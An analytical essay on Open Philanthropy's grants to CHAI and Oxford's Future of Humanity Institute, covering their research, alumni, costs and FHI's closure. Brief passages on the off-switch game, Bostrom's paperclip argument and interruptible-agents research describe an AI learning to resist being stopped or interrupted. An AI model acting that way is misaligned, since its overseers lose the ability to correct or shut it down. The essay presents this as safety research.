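Russell's *Human Compatible*, published in 2019, argues that AI systems should be uncertain about human preferences, as the robot in the off-switch game is. A revised edition came out in Britain in September 2023. In 2021 the BBC chose Russell as the first computer scientist to give its Reith Lectures. His textbook may reach more students than anything else CHAI's members have written. CHAI says more than 1,300 universities use it. The fourth edition, from 2020, introduces AI safety, but most of its ethics chapter covers more immediate problems such as discrimination.

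CHAI has held a workshop every year since its first full year of operation. Rice's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* dates the second to April 2018. More than 200 people attended in 2023 and again in 2024, when CHAI counted over 60 speakers and panelists. In October 2022, the center also held its first government-funded workshop, a National Science Foundation event for 51 people on building AI systems with provable safety properties. These meetings are among the more direct ways to make a topic respectable, since they bring established researchers together with students who are considering working on it.

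Policy work grew quickly after the release of ChatGPT. In the first half of 2023, Russell met officials or politicians from Britain, the United States, France and Singapore, among others, and gave talks or testimony to several more governments. Russell reports that his involvement was "instrumental" in getting the European Union's AI Act to treat recommender systems, which choose what people see online, as high-risk. The European Parliament's 2023 draft did include the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms, but the law adopted in 2024 left them out. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the center, co-wrote a brief on social media algorithms that came up during oral arguments at the US Supreme Court.

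The effects of these meetings are hard to measure, and most of this information comes from CHAI's own report. The timing still supports the case for training experts early. When governments wanted advice in 2023, Russell had a book, a research program and seven years of experience running a center on the subject.

| Benefit | Date | Years after August 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | 2017 | 1 |
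| Second annual workshop | April 2018 | Under 2 |
| Spending reaches $2 million a year | 2019 | About 3 |
| *Human Compatible* | 2019 | 3 |
| Reith Lectures | 2021 | 5 |
| First students who began after the launch finish | 2022 | About 6 |
| Government-funded workshop | October 2022 | 6 |
| Go paper at ICML, and heavy demand from governments | 2023 | 7 |

CHAI produced research and publicity within the first grant term. The listed students who began after the launch started graduating in year six, as scheduled, but the founding grant had ended by then. A reviewer in August 2021 would have found a popular book and many papers, but no graduates from this group.

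### What would have happened without the grant

Russell had about $2.1 million from other sources in 2016, so his research would have continued without the grant to CHAI, but he would probably not have opened a center. His largest existing grant, from the Leverhulme Trust, paid about a tenth as much per year as CHAI spent in 2018.

Later funders would not have quickly replaced Open Philanthropy's money. According to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy had given CHAI more than $17.1 million by June 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given almost $780,000, and Effective Altruism Funds a little more than $120,000. Open Philanthropy supplied about 95% of the money from these three sources. Other donors might have given more if Open Philanthropy had given nothing, but none had offered a comparable sum in 2016.

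Some of the center's output would have existed without the grant. Hadfield-Menell was three years into his doctorate when CHAI opened, and his three advisors were already at Berkeley. Russell would probably have written a book on AI risk and talked to governments, perhaps later and with less help. The annual workshops, the internships and the jobs for postdocs and engineers depended much more on the grant.

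CHAI's effect on its doctoral students' careers depends on how many would have entered AI safety without the center. Suppose, as an illustration, that half of the five who began in 2017 or later and one in five of the eight who began earlier would not have. That comes to about four people. CHAI spent $6.35 million from 2018 to 2021, or about $1.6 million for each of the four. This figure excludes spending in other years, the two students without start dates, and everything the center produced besides graduates.

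A donor could compare funding the center with funding fellowships. If a five-year fellowship costs $500,000 and changes the career of one recipient in three, each changed career costs $1.5 million. On these guesses, the two methods cost about the same per changed career, and the center also produced papers, workshops and postdocs. Fellowships would be the better choice if they changed half of their recipients' careers. The comparison depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured, but a funder could estimate them by asking former students and rejected applicants what they would have done otherwise.

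### CHAI in 2026

Russell still runs CHAI. Its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) announced a meeting in California from 4 to 7 June for about 250 invited researchers, practitioners and policymakers. It called for posters on 15 topics, including guardrails for language models, formal verification and AI governance. The four research topics in Open Philanthropy's 2016 description were all about human values and how a machine could learn them. The center has since broadened along with the field, which keeps it relevant but makes it less distinctive.

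CHAI's present size is uncertain because parts of the page listing its members are years old. One entry says that a professor will move to Princeton in July 2018. The page lists ten faculty members and 16 staff, researchers and fellows, in addition to students. The newer faculty include Emma Pierson, who studies inequality and healthcare, and Serina Chang, who works on AI, public health and social science. Their work broadens the center's range but does not replace Dragan's research on how robots can learn what people want.

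There are no comparable public figures for recent output or spending. CHAI's *News* page links to only one annual report, which covers the period ending in May 2023. A donor deciding whether to support CHAI now would need to ask for its accounts, and ask how many students have graduated since then and where they work.

The five-year renewal of January 2021 nominally ended in early 2026, and there appears to be no public record of another general grant. Judging by the EA Forum total for 2022, the April 2024 change to the renewal added about $600,000. The lack of an announcement does not mean that CHAI is running out of money. The $11 million it had at the end of 2021 would last until about the spring of 2028 at the spending it planned for 2022, or until the end of 2026 if it spent $2.2 million a year. At the higher rate, the money would run out before a new doctoral student could finish.

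## What FHI produced in nineteen years

CHAI opened with Open Philanthropy's money, so nearly all of its work is relevant to judging that grant. FHI had been running for more than eleven years when Open Philanthropy made its first large grant to it in March 2017. Bostrom had already published *Superintelligence*, which was a reason for the grants and so can't count as one of their benefits.

### Before the large grants

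FHI's early research was mainly about the ethics of human enhancement, but its members soon took up other subjects. In November 2006 they started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about rationality and the future, which the economist Robin Hanson later took over. The blog led to LessWrong, a forum where people discussed AI risk long before most academics did.

In 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published a collection of essays on the same subject. AI was only one of the dangers covered, which also included asteroid impacts, nuclear war, totalitarianism and advanced nanotechnology. Sandberg considers the conference an important step in building an academic community around these risks.

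Much of FHI's best early work was about how to reason when there is little evidence. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out a flaw in estimates of very unlikely disasters. Suppose physicists calculate that a new particle accelerator has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their calculation is wrong, and the danger would then be 1 in 10,000, the total risk is

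0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

or about 1 in 10 million. That is roughly 100 times the official estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. These numbers are invented, but the three researchers used this reasoning to show that earlier safety studies of accelerators were somewhat flawed.

In a 2016 paper, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg described a problem they called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing instructions for making a dangerous virus. If each of five laboratories independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With 20 laboratories it is 88%. The risk grows with the size of the group even if everyone means well. They recommended that people in this position defer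 to the group's judgment.

FHI's move toward AI began with a conference in January 2011, where participants could read an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety. In September 2013 it hosted another conference in Oxford. Stuart Russell gave the keynote, three years before he launched CHAI.

Part of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) rests on two claims that Bostrom had published in 2012. The first is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make a machine kind. The second is that many different goals give a system the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could therefore resist being stopped for the same reason as the robot in CHAI's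 off-switch game. The two claims don't show that developers will build such a machine, but together they explain why one could be dangerous without being hostile to people.

Armstrong worked on a practical version of the same problem with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. A machine that learns from rewards may learn to avoid human interruptions if they reduce its reward. Their 2016 paper, published a year before the off-switch game, showed that some standard learning methods do not have this problem and that others are easy to fix.

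New organizations also came out of FHI before the large grants. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an FHI administrator, helped start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and became its first executive director. An Oxford program that began in 2011 and had close ties to FHI supported the work in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that automation might put 47% of jobs at risk. The estimate was about which jobs machines might become able to do, though many people took it as a forecast of unemployment.

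### After 2017

Allan Dafoe's Governance of AI Program, which started in 2017, became FHI's largest team. Its members studied how governments and companies should handle advanced AI, a subject that had few full-time researchers. In 2018 Dafoe published a research agenda, and Jeffrey Ding wrote a report on China's AI capabilities that corrected several common misconceptions. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to share extraordinarily large profits. The team became independent in 2021, mainly to escape the faculty's restrictions.

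The Research Scholars Programme and a set of doctoral scholarships began in 2018. FHI had found that many applicants for its ordinary jobs were interested only in narrow topics. The programme gave promising young researchers two years to explore and learn from the institute's staff. The scholarships were for doctoral students already at Oxford, in subjects including law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology.

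FHI's biosecurity team studied how to trace an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it, and when biologists should keep dangerous findings secret. During the pandemic, FHI researchers set up a forecasting project that advised several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. In a 2021 paper in *Science*, Jan Brauner and colleagues, some of them at FHI, compared how well different restrictions had slowed COVID-19. They found that closing schools and universities, banning gatherings of more than ten people and closing many face-to-face businesses had each worked well, while stay-at-home orders added relatively little. Sandberg says the paper became one of the ten most widely referenced in the journal's history. That is hard to believe if he means citations by other researchers, though the paper was certainly influential.

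Ord's *The Precipice*, a book for general readers about existential risk, came out in March 2020. Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, quoted Ord in a speech to the United Nations in 2021. By then FHI had passed its peak of about 40 staff.

### What the large grants paid for

The list of key papers on the Future of Humanity Institute's website gives a rough idea of how the institute's research changed. The next table counts the 58 papers that date from the institute's lifetime, leaving out three that Bostrom wrote before 2005. It counts one paper only once, although the website lists it under two headings.

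| Subject | 2005 to 2017 | 2018 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance | 2 | 7 |
| Biological risk | 0 | 4 |
| AI safety | 5 | 3 |
| Existential and catastrophic risk | 10 | 3 |
| Human enhancement | 4 | 0 |
| Other subjects | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 32 | 26 |

FHI went from about two and a half key papers a year to a little over four, while its staff grew several times over. This fits the funder's warning that extra money would bring diminishing returns. But a count of papers leaves out the training that took up much of the new money, and people at FHI presumably chose which papers to list. The 2018 award also contributed little to the four papers dated that year, because Open Philanthropy recommended it only in July.

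The growth was in governance and biosecurity, which were among the main purposes of the 2018 award. Open Philanthropy says its 2017 grant also helped fund part of the governance program. The funder can reasonably claim much of the credit for those teams' work at Oxford, and some for what they did after leaving, since an independent governance center needed an experienced team to start with.

The governance program would probably have existed without the 2018 award, because Dafoe had already started it and FHI had opened a center for AI strategy in 2016. The award mainly allowed the team to grow quickly enough to be viable on its own by 2021. Open Philanthropy's contribution to FHI's biosecurity work began with the 2016 grant to hire Piers Millett, which it justified together with its general support for FHI (Open Philanthropy 2017).

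*The Precipice* is harder to attribute to the grants. It came out during the 2018 award period, but Ord was one of Bostrom's earliest hires and had studied existential risk for years. The money may have given him research help and lively colleagues, but he would probably have written a similar book anyway. The same is true of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), since Open Philanthropy noted in 2017 that other funders already paid for his work.

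FHI's most original ideas mostly predate the grants. In the online discussion of Sandberg's history, Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar, listed 14 concepts and arguments for which he thought FHI deserved significant credit. Ten of them date from before 2017, and at least two, including existential risk, go back to papers Bostrom wrote before he founded the institute. The four later ones include Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, the idea that some future technology might make civilization's destruction almost certain unless countries cooperate far better than they do now.

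Books like *Superintelligence* are rare, and their success depends partly on luck and timing, so a funder who chooses a center because of one should expect its next work to be less exceptional. After 2017 FHI mainly produced trained people and new teams, which are easier to plan for than another bestseller.

### What became of the people

Ough (2025) writes in *The Misfit Prodigy* that Jan Leike, after a period at FHI, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback with Paul Christiano. Major developers use this method to train language models. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly.

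FHI deserves only a little of the credit for this. Leike, Christiano and their colleagues published the best-known early paper on the method in 2017, while working mainly at OpenAI and DeepMind. Open Philanthropy had made its first large grant only a few months earlier, so the grant cannot have contributed much. FHI may have strengthened Leike's interest in safety, and Owain Evans and others there were working on related ways for people to supervise a learning system. Leike later led alignment research at OpenAI and had moved to Anthropic by 2024.

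FHI has a much better claim to Evans's work, because he did a lot of it there. TruthfulQA, released in 2021, tests whether language models tell the truth. It consists of questions that people often get wrong because of a popular misconception, which a model that has learned to imitate human writing may repeat. According to Ough, Evans produced the test with two research scholars, and major developers were still using it in 2025. The scholars' part in it is one of the clearer benefits of the training program. Evans now runs Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley.

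Dafoe's case is the strongest. FHI gave him a team, money and an Oxford affiliation when very few institutions would have hired a group to work on AI governance. He later moved to Google DeepMind, where he works on safety and governance, and the center he started continued without him. He might have built a similar group at another university, but it would probably have started later and been smaller.

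Katja Grace worked with Evans, Dafoe and others on the 2016 survey of AI researchers. Her organization, AI Impacts, dates from 2014, so the survey is better described as a collaboration than as the project that became AI Impacts, which is how Ough describes it. FHI had already surveyed experts in 2011 and again a few years later. Grace later led AI Impacts' surveys of 2022 and 2023, which are some of the best evidence that support for safety research has grown. FHI deserves credit for helping to make such surveys normal, but Grace's later career doesn't show much about the effect of the large grants.

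Moorhouse, one of the research scholars, later worked at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, and is now at Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought's page *Fin Moorhouse* lists articles from 2025 and 2026, several written with William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. The Berkman Klein Center's page *Fin Moorhouse* lists a public discussion of AI policy at Harvard in April 2026. Jan Kulveit joined FHI in 2018, led the COVID-19 forecasting project and stayed until 2023.

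These are successful people whom FHI's admirers like to mention, so their careers are weak evidence of how the typical scholar fared. There appears to be no public list of all the Research Scholars Programme's participants and what they did next. A funder could compile one in a few days. It would be more useful if it also covered applicants who nearly got in, since FHI chose people who were already talented and interested in its subjects.

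Some of the senior staff stayed in the field after the closure but no longer worked together. Ough reported in 2024 that Ord was working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, Armstrong was at an AI safety company he had co-founded, and Sandberg was at the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research.

### How the institute worked

Bostrom tried to protect his researchers from ordinary academic duties. They did not have to teach, and as funding became easier to find, they felt less pressure to publish in conventional journals. They held very few planning meetings. Most discussion took place in a room lined with whiteboards, where people left interesting ideas up for days so colleagues could add to them.

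He protected his own time just as carefully. Tanya Singh, who worked at FHI for five years and was at times his assistant, told Ough that she had knocked on his door only seven or eight times. This helped him write books but was less good for junior staff who needed advice.

FHI hired people on short contracts and offered extensions to only about 30% of them. Sandberg thinks this let FHI take chances on unusual candidates and attracted people who loved the work more than their careers. The philosopher Richard Chappell replied in the discussion of the report that short contracts also exclude good mid-career academics, especially those with families, who will not give up a permanent job for a temporary one. Chappell seems right about senior hires. Short contracts suited people in their twenties much better, and they may have contributed to the shortage of supervisors that worried Open Philanthropy.

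Short contracts also require constant hiring. Suppose a center has 40 people on three-year contracts and extends 30% of them once, for another three years. People stay for 3.9 years on average, so the center must fill about ten posts a year to stay the same size. If contracts and extensions last two years instead, it must fill about 15. This turnover gave FHI a steady supply of alumni but made any hiring freeze more damaging.

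The researchers' freedom depended on administrators who dealt with the university for them, and some of these administrators worked far too hard. Carrick Flynn, a former member of the administrative team, confirmed reports of 21- and 22-hour workdays and described lasting harm to people's health and families. Ó hÉigeartaigh said the institute praised such sacrifices when it should have fixed the problems that caused them. An institute copying FHI's method would need to budget for many more administrators.

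### Criticism of FHI and its ideas

Most favorable accounts of FHI come from people who worked there. Even the funder's assessment was not fully independent, because Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2017 grant, had written one of the institute's key papers two years earlier. Ough is a journalist, but he relied heavily on interviews with former staff. Oxford acknowledged an "important contribution to this emerging field" in its statement on the closure, though a university has little reason to criticize an institute it has just closed.

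In the discussion of Sandberg's report, a commenter using the name Arepo argued that an ordinary philosophy faculty would see Moorhouse's list as very few papers for nearly two decades. Arepo added that Bostrom's fame outside academia rested on only a handful of them. Another commenter, Linch, answered that FHI's members had influenced powerful people and large companies far more than typical philosophers do.

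The objection about the number of papers is weak, since Moorhouse was listing ideas and FHI published far more papers than that. Arepo's point about prestige is better. A philosophy department gains standing when other philosophers admire its work, and those philosophers may not care whether an AI company admires it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the Research Scholars Programme, suggested that FHI had benefited from Oxford's prestige and would eventually have added more to it than it had taken. That could be true, but a faculty has to decide whether to keep an institute long before anyone knows.

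Other critics reject the moral argument behind much of the research. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom quoted an estimate that every century of delay in settling space could cost at least 10⁴⁶ potential lives. He concluded that, on a utilitarian view, preventing extinction matters even more than settling space quickly, because extinction would lose the whole future. By that estimate, an action with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of saving one century's worth of those lives has an expected value of 10¹⁶ lives, more than a million times the number of people alive today. A critic can reasonably say that a method is wrong if it lets such tiny probabilities outweigh every present need.

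Bostrom knew about this problem and published a short paper on a version of it, "Pascal's mugging", in 2009. The best reply is that the case for work on existential risk does not depend on tiny probabilities. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in six. If the risk is even a tenth of that, people alive today have good reason to reduce it, whatever they think about distant generations. The disagreement is then about whether Ord's estimate is roughly right. He based much of it on judgment because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate.

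Émile Torres, a former supporter of longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, argues that it has its roots in eugenics. Torres and other critics cite a racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996 and repudiated when he published it himself in 2023. Oxford investigated and accepted that his apology was sincere. The email is not evidence that caring about future people is wrong. The criticism is more relevant to FHI's work on human enhancement, including a 2014 paper about selecting embryos for intelligence, but this work was a small part of the institute's research by the time Open Philanthropy became its main funder.

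Some of the most useful criticism of *Superintelligence* came from inside FHI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that safety researchers were too focused on a single powerful agent with its own goals. He suggested that companies might instead build many specialized AI services, which could do most of the same work with less risk of one system taking control. Sandberg thinks Drexler anticipated much of what happened with language models. Drexler was partly right, since people use these models as general services, but developers have also worked hard to turn them into agents that carry out long tasks.

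Sandberg's main regret about FHI's thinking is that its members came to share a picture of the future that may have needed more challenge. They could disagree with their director in public, as Drexler did in his report. But people who join an institute because they admire its founder's books will usually share his assumptions, and a funder who already agrees with them is unlikely to notice this. Paying outside critics to review the research would have cost very little compared with the 2018 award.

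*Superintelligence* may also have made the danger worse. Sam Altman called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk, and in December 2015 he helped found OpenAI, which later became one of the leading developers. A book that convinces ambitious people of AI's power may lead them to build it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had shown in a 2013 model how a winner-takes-all race could push developers to neglect safety. However, DeepMind was already operating by 2011, and the technical progress that made AI profitable did not depend on Bostrom. The book probably affected who joined the race more than whether there was one, and some of those who joined took safety more seriously because they had read it.

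## How FHI came to be closed

The Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring or raising money in 2020. FHI's staff left as their contracts ran out, and in late 2023 the faculty declined to renew the contracts that remained. These events are undisputed, but people disagree about why the faculty acted as it did. Nearly all the testimony comes from former FHI staff, who have written and spoken about the closure at length. Oxford has published a few sentences, and the faculty's chair declined to comment to Ough, whose account is the most detailed.

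### Friction before the freeze

Relations were already poor in 2011, when Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh joined FHI. In the online discussion of Sandberg's history, he recalled that his colleagues saw the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh started meeting the administrator once a month to go through FHI's plans. Almost everything FHI wanted was possible if somebody followed a procedure or told the right person first. FHI had been skipping those steps, which made a lot of extra work for the faculty. Once the meetings began, the administrator often worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines, and one Easter Monday he helped with a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

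By this account, a monthly meeting fixed much of the problem, but FHI was still small then. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg (2024) compares Oxford to a coral reef with many odd holes where unusual fish can live, and writes that FHI "grew too big for its hole". He thinks a growing organization also has to strengthen its relationships with its neighbors. His floor plan shows FHI's offices at their most crowded, in October 2019, a little over a year after Open Philanthropy's largest award.

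Releasing one small grant took 308 emails, and FHI's administrators jokingly called that amount of work "one Oxford". At five minutes per email, it comes to about 26 hours, or more than three working days. University office staff had to deal with many of the same emails, so the process took up their time too.

Other disputes were petty. According to Ough, the university criticized FHI's staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for traveling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. None of this would normally threaten an institute, but a faculty that keeps having to fix small problems has less patience for a large request.

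Several FHI staff told Ough that relations got worse after Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018. That was also the year of the £13.3 million award and the start of FHI's programs for research scholars and doctoral students. Even if the staff are right about the date, the cause could have been the new chair, the extra work or both.

In 2019, FHI's staff listed possible threats to the institute in a shared document and voted on them, a former member told Ough. Many suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", and some specifically mentioned the hiring freeze. Other accounts date the freeze to 2020, so either the former member misremembered the year or the faculty had already restricted hiring in some way.

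### The freeze

The Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement says the faculty imposed the freeze on hiring and fundraising, starting in 2020. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and attributes it to the university. The freeze shocked FHI despite the earlier warnings. Every former staff member he interviewed believed it was meant to throttle the institute's work. FHI sometimes negotiated exceptions, but the freeze was never fully lifted.

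A hiring freeze does little immediate harm to a department of permanent professors, but it was much more dangerous for FHI because it employed people on short contracts. The next table shows how quickly an institute with 40 staff would shrink if their contracts ended at evenly spaced times and the host allowed no new hires or extensions.

| Time since the freeze | Staff left, two-year contracts | Staff left, three-year contracts |
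|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20 | 27 |
| 18 months | 10 | 20 |
| 24 months | 0 | 13 |
| 36 months | 0 | 0 |

The faculty made its final decision on contracts about three years after the freeze began, by which time every three-year contract signed before the freeze would have ended. FHI still had staff because the faculty had allowed some exceptions, and probably some extensions. FHI would have disappeared even without a formal decision to close it. Bostrom told Ough he had expected the faculty to let the institute "bleed out".

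FHI tried to bypass the faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor, who runs the university, to give FHI more autonomy. Ough doesn't date the request, but in his account it comes after the freeze and before August 2021. FHI staff told him that it "did not go down well with Oxford". Universities are sensitive about donors interfering in their governance, and the faculty may have seen the request as a rich donor's attempt to overrule them. Even the 2018 award did not give Open Philanthropy enough influence to end the freeze.

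FHI's governance team left Oxford in 2021. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the Research Scholars Programme, resigned that August. In a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with FHI's staff and some allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom delegated badly and put too little effort into communicating with staff. He also wrote that FHI had suffered because Bostrom had put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university.

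Someone other than Cotton-Barratt passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that it was well-meant but "set us back administratively by about a year". The freeze had begun the year before, so the letter can't have caused it. But the letter may have made the faculty less willing to lift the freeze, because one of FHI's senior people had confirmed some of the complaints the faculty probably had.

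After the worst of the pandemic, FHI's staff returned to work in Trajan House, an office building on the edge of Oxford that they shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar nonprofits. University rules barred them from using the building's nap room. More seriously, FHI lost the ability to update its website in 2022, as Sandberg mentions in an appendix to his history.

Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs at FHI, left in June 2022. By then, Ough reports, FHI had no more staff than when she arrived in 2017. The faculty replaced her with an administrator who worked a fraction of her hours. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, remembered the period as a "slow death".

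### FTX, the email and the closure

For a few months in 2022, it looked as if donations from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, might change FHI's prospects. He was planning to give large sums to projects concerned with the long-run future, and people from Trajan House, including FHI staff, traveled back and forth to his base in the Bahamas. FTX collapsed late that year. The collapse removed a possible source of money, although the faculty's ban on fundraising would have made it hard for FHI to accept it anyway. Bankman-Fried's fraud also damaged the reputation of effective altruism and of groups close to it, including FHI.

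On 9 January 2023, Sandberg posted Bostrom's apology for a racist email from 1996. Bostrom had sent the email to a mailing list when he was 23, during a discussion about offensive ways of speaking. In it, he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people, said he liked how blunt that sentence was, and used a racial slur when describing how others would hear it. He published the email himself after learning that Émile Torres had found it and was likely to publish it.

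Bostrom called the email disgusting and said he had apologized within 24 hours of sending it. He also wrote that unequal access to education, food and health care was deeply unfair and could lead to differences in cognitive ability, but said he lacked the expertise to judge whether genes also contributed to differences between groups. Many readers, including some FHI staff, thought this made the apology worse. One former member called it "insensitive".

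The university suspended Bostrom while it and the faculty investigated. He could not contact his colleagues or work for FHI. When his staff asked what would happen to the institute, the university refused to discuss it with them because that was a matter for the director. FHI therefore had nobody who could negotiate on its behalf for much of 2023. In August a university representative told Bostrom, "We do not consider you to be a racist", and accepted that his apology was sincere. He then returned to work.

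The faculty made its decision about the remaining contracts only a few months later. In March 2024 a university IT worker interrupted Hammond at his desk and told him that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April, and university staff told the other organizations in Trajan House not to use its empty room.

### The explanations

Most former staff blame the faculty. Sandberg writes of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and Carrick Flynn, who says he handled the 308 emails, wrote in the online discussion that Oxford killed FHI. Bostrom complained of a "pressure to conform", according to the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell. He told Ough that the faculty was used to hiring a teacher of ancient philosophy and replacing them with another 40 years later, whereas FHI wanted to hire quickly as its questions changed. Others suspected resentment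 of FHI's fame and money, or personal grudges.

A culture clash is easy to believe because it would explain how both sides behaved without assuming malice. The claim that the faculty wanted to destroy FHI needs stronger evidence. FHI's staff inferred that motive from the effects of the faculty's actions, and no document or statement from a faculty member has confirmed it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh put much more of the blame on FHI. "FHI constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", he wrote of his own time there, and he thought most of these battles had nothing to do with intellectual freedom. He remembered Bostrom being stubborn about things as minor as fonts and expensive cups. He advised groups with unusual ideas to be easy to work with in other ways. He also admired Bostrom's independence and thought his stubbornness had contributed to it. Flynn, who had also dealt with the faculty,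 disagreed with Ó hÉigeartaigh about how to divide the blame.

Sandberg partly agrees with Ó hÉigeartaigh. He says FHI put too little effort into university politics and made several serious mistakes in its messages to other parts of Oxford because it misjudged how people would take them. FHI also kept its informal way of working for too long as it grew. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar and a critic of FHI's research, told Ough that Bostrom had led autocratically and overridden warning signs. She thought his stubbornness might suit a philosopher but not the head of an institute in a politically difficult position.

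These criticisms deserve a lot of weight because most of them come from people who had worked hard for FHI and wanted it to survive. Cotton-Barratt was also writing in 2021, before anyone knew that FHI would close.

Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, thought that the faculty valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". If he is right, the faculty had little reason to put up with the extra work. An academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers did not seem to have much regard for FHI.

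The university told Bostrom that it closed FHI because it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. This explanation is at least plausible for the years of rapid growth, since even FHI's admirers agree that the faculty's administrators could not keep up with the institute's hiring. But donors contribute to overhead partly to pay for such work. If the 2018 award included overhead at 10% of direct costs and FHI had spent the whole award, the overhead would have been about £1.2 million, or £400,000 a year. That could have paid for several administrators, but it would not have solved the problem if Oxford's central offices kept most of the money, or if the faculty did not want to expand its staff for an institute whose funding might end in three years.

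The press and FHI's critics paid most attention to its reputation. Reports of the closure mentioned the scandals around effective altruism, and *The Guardian* identified Bostrom in a headline by his support from Elon Musk, who had given £1 million for AI research in 2015. Bostrom had also become known for a racist email, which gave Oxford a reason to distance itself from FHI. He says that when he asked, the university told him the email had nothing to do with the closure. Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted him.

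Oxford's statement doesn't settle any of this. The university said it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and that, after doing so, "the decision was made to close the Future of Humanity Institute". It added that researchers elsewhere at Oxford would probably continue the work. When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it gave him the same statement. The faculty may have good reasons that it cannot publish, particularly if they concern individual employees, so its silence is not necessarily an admission.

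### What the dates rule out

Some of these explanations can be tested against the order of events. The table gives the date of the earliest clear evidence for each one.

| Explanation | Earliest evidence | Problem with it as the only cause |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction by the faculty | 2018 | Nobody from the faculty has confirmed a motive |
| An uncooperative institute | 2011 | FHI behaved this way for years without a freeze |
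| Different measures of worth | 2015 to 2017 | The faculty still accepted the 2018 award |
| Limited administrative capacity | 2018 | The closure came after FHI had shrunk |
| Damage to reputation | 2022 and 2023 | The freeze came first |

FTX collapsed about two years after the freeze began, and Bostrom published the email a little later, so neither event can have caused the freeze. A participant in the online discussion said that Oxford had consulted them in a review of FHI's position before the controversy over the email, and described relations as "already highly dysfunctional". Musk's gift came before the freeze, but Oxford was happy to announce a much larger one for FHI in 2018, so an embarrassing donor is unlikely to have been the main problem.

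The scandals could still have hastened FHI's closure. In 2021, a dean or vice-chancellor might have wanted to save a famous institute from a quarrel with its faculty, but by 2023 they had much less to gain from defending it. Bostrom's suspension also stopped FHI from negotiating while its remaining contracts were running out, which would have hurt it even if everyone at Oxford had believed his apology from the start.

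The pandemic is another possible cause of the freeze, because a university worried about its income may stop hiring. But donors paid many of FHI's salaries, and a ban on fundraising saves no money. The ban makes more sense if the faculty thought FHI was already too large, either because the faculty could not handle the work or because it disliked the institute.

The faculty's limited capacity is a better explanation for the start of the freeze than for the closure. By mid-2022, FHI was no larger than it had been in 2017, when the faculty had been able to cope with it. But FHI may have needed more of the faculty's help as it shrank. Its own administrators had done an enormous amount of the work, and once Singh left, the faculty had to lend it an administrator.

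Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI. Ough assumes that the lab replaced FHI, with a completely new staff and more interest in classical philosophy. The faculty could evidently take on some new research on AI. But a new lab can be much less work than an old institute with a backlog of disputes, so the announcement does not prove that the official reason was false.

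FHI was most likely closed because its growth after 2018 made the faculty unwilling to keep tolerating a relationship that had long been bad. FHI had always annoyed its host, but an institute of 40 people can create far more work than one with four researchers. The freeze then made both sides more hostile. The available evidence can't show how much the faculty was motivated by lack of capacity and how much by dislike, and either motive would have led to very similar decisions.

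At a gathering in an Oxford pub after the closure, Toby Ord said that FHI's death had been "overdetermined", meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. He seems right about the last two years. The freeze would have emptied FHI even without the scandals, and the scandals might have ended it even without the freeze, given its poor relationship with its faculty. It is less clear that the freeze itself was inevitable. Ó hÉigeartaigh's monthly meetings suggest that a patient go-between could have prevented some of the trouble, though he suspects the later conflict was too entrenched for this to work.

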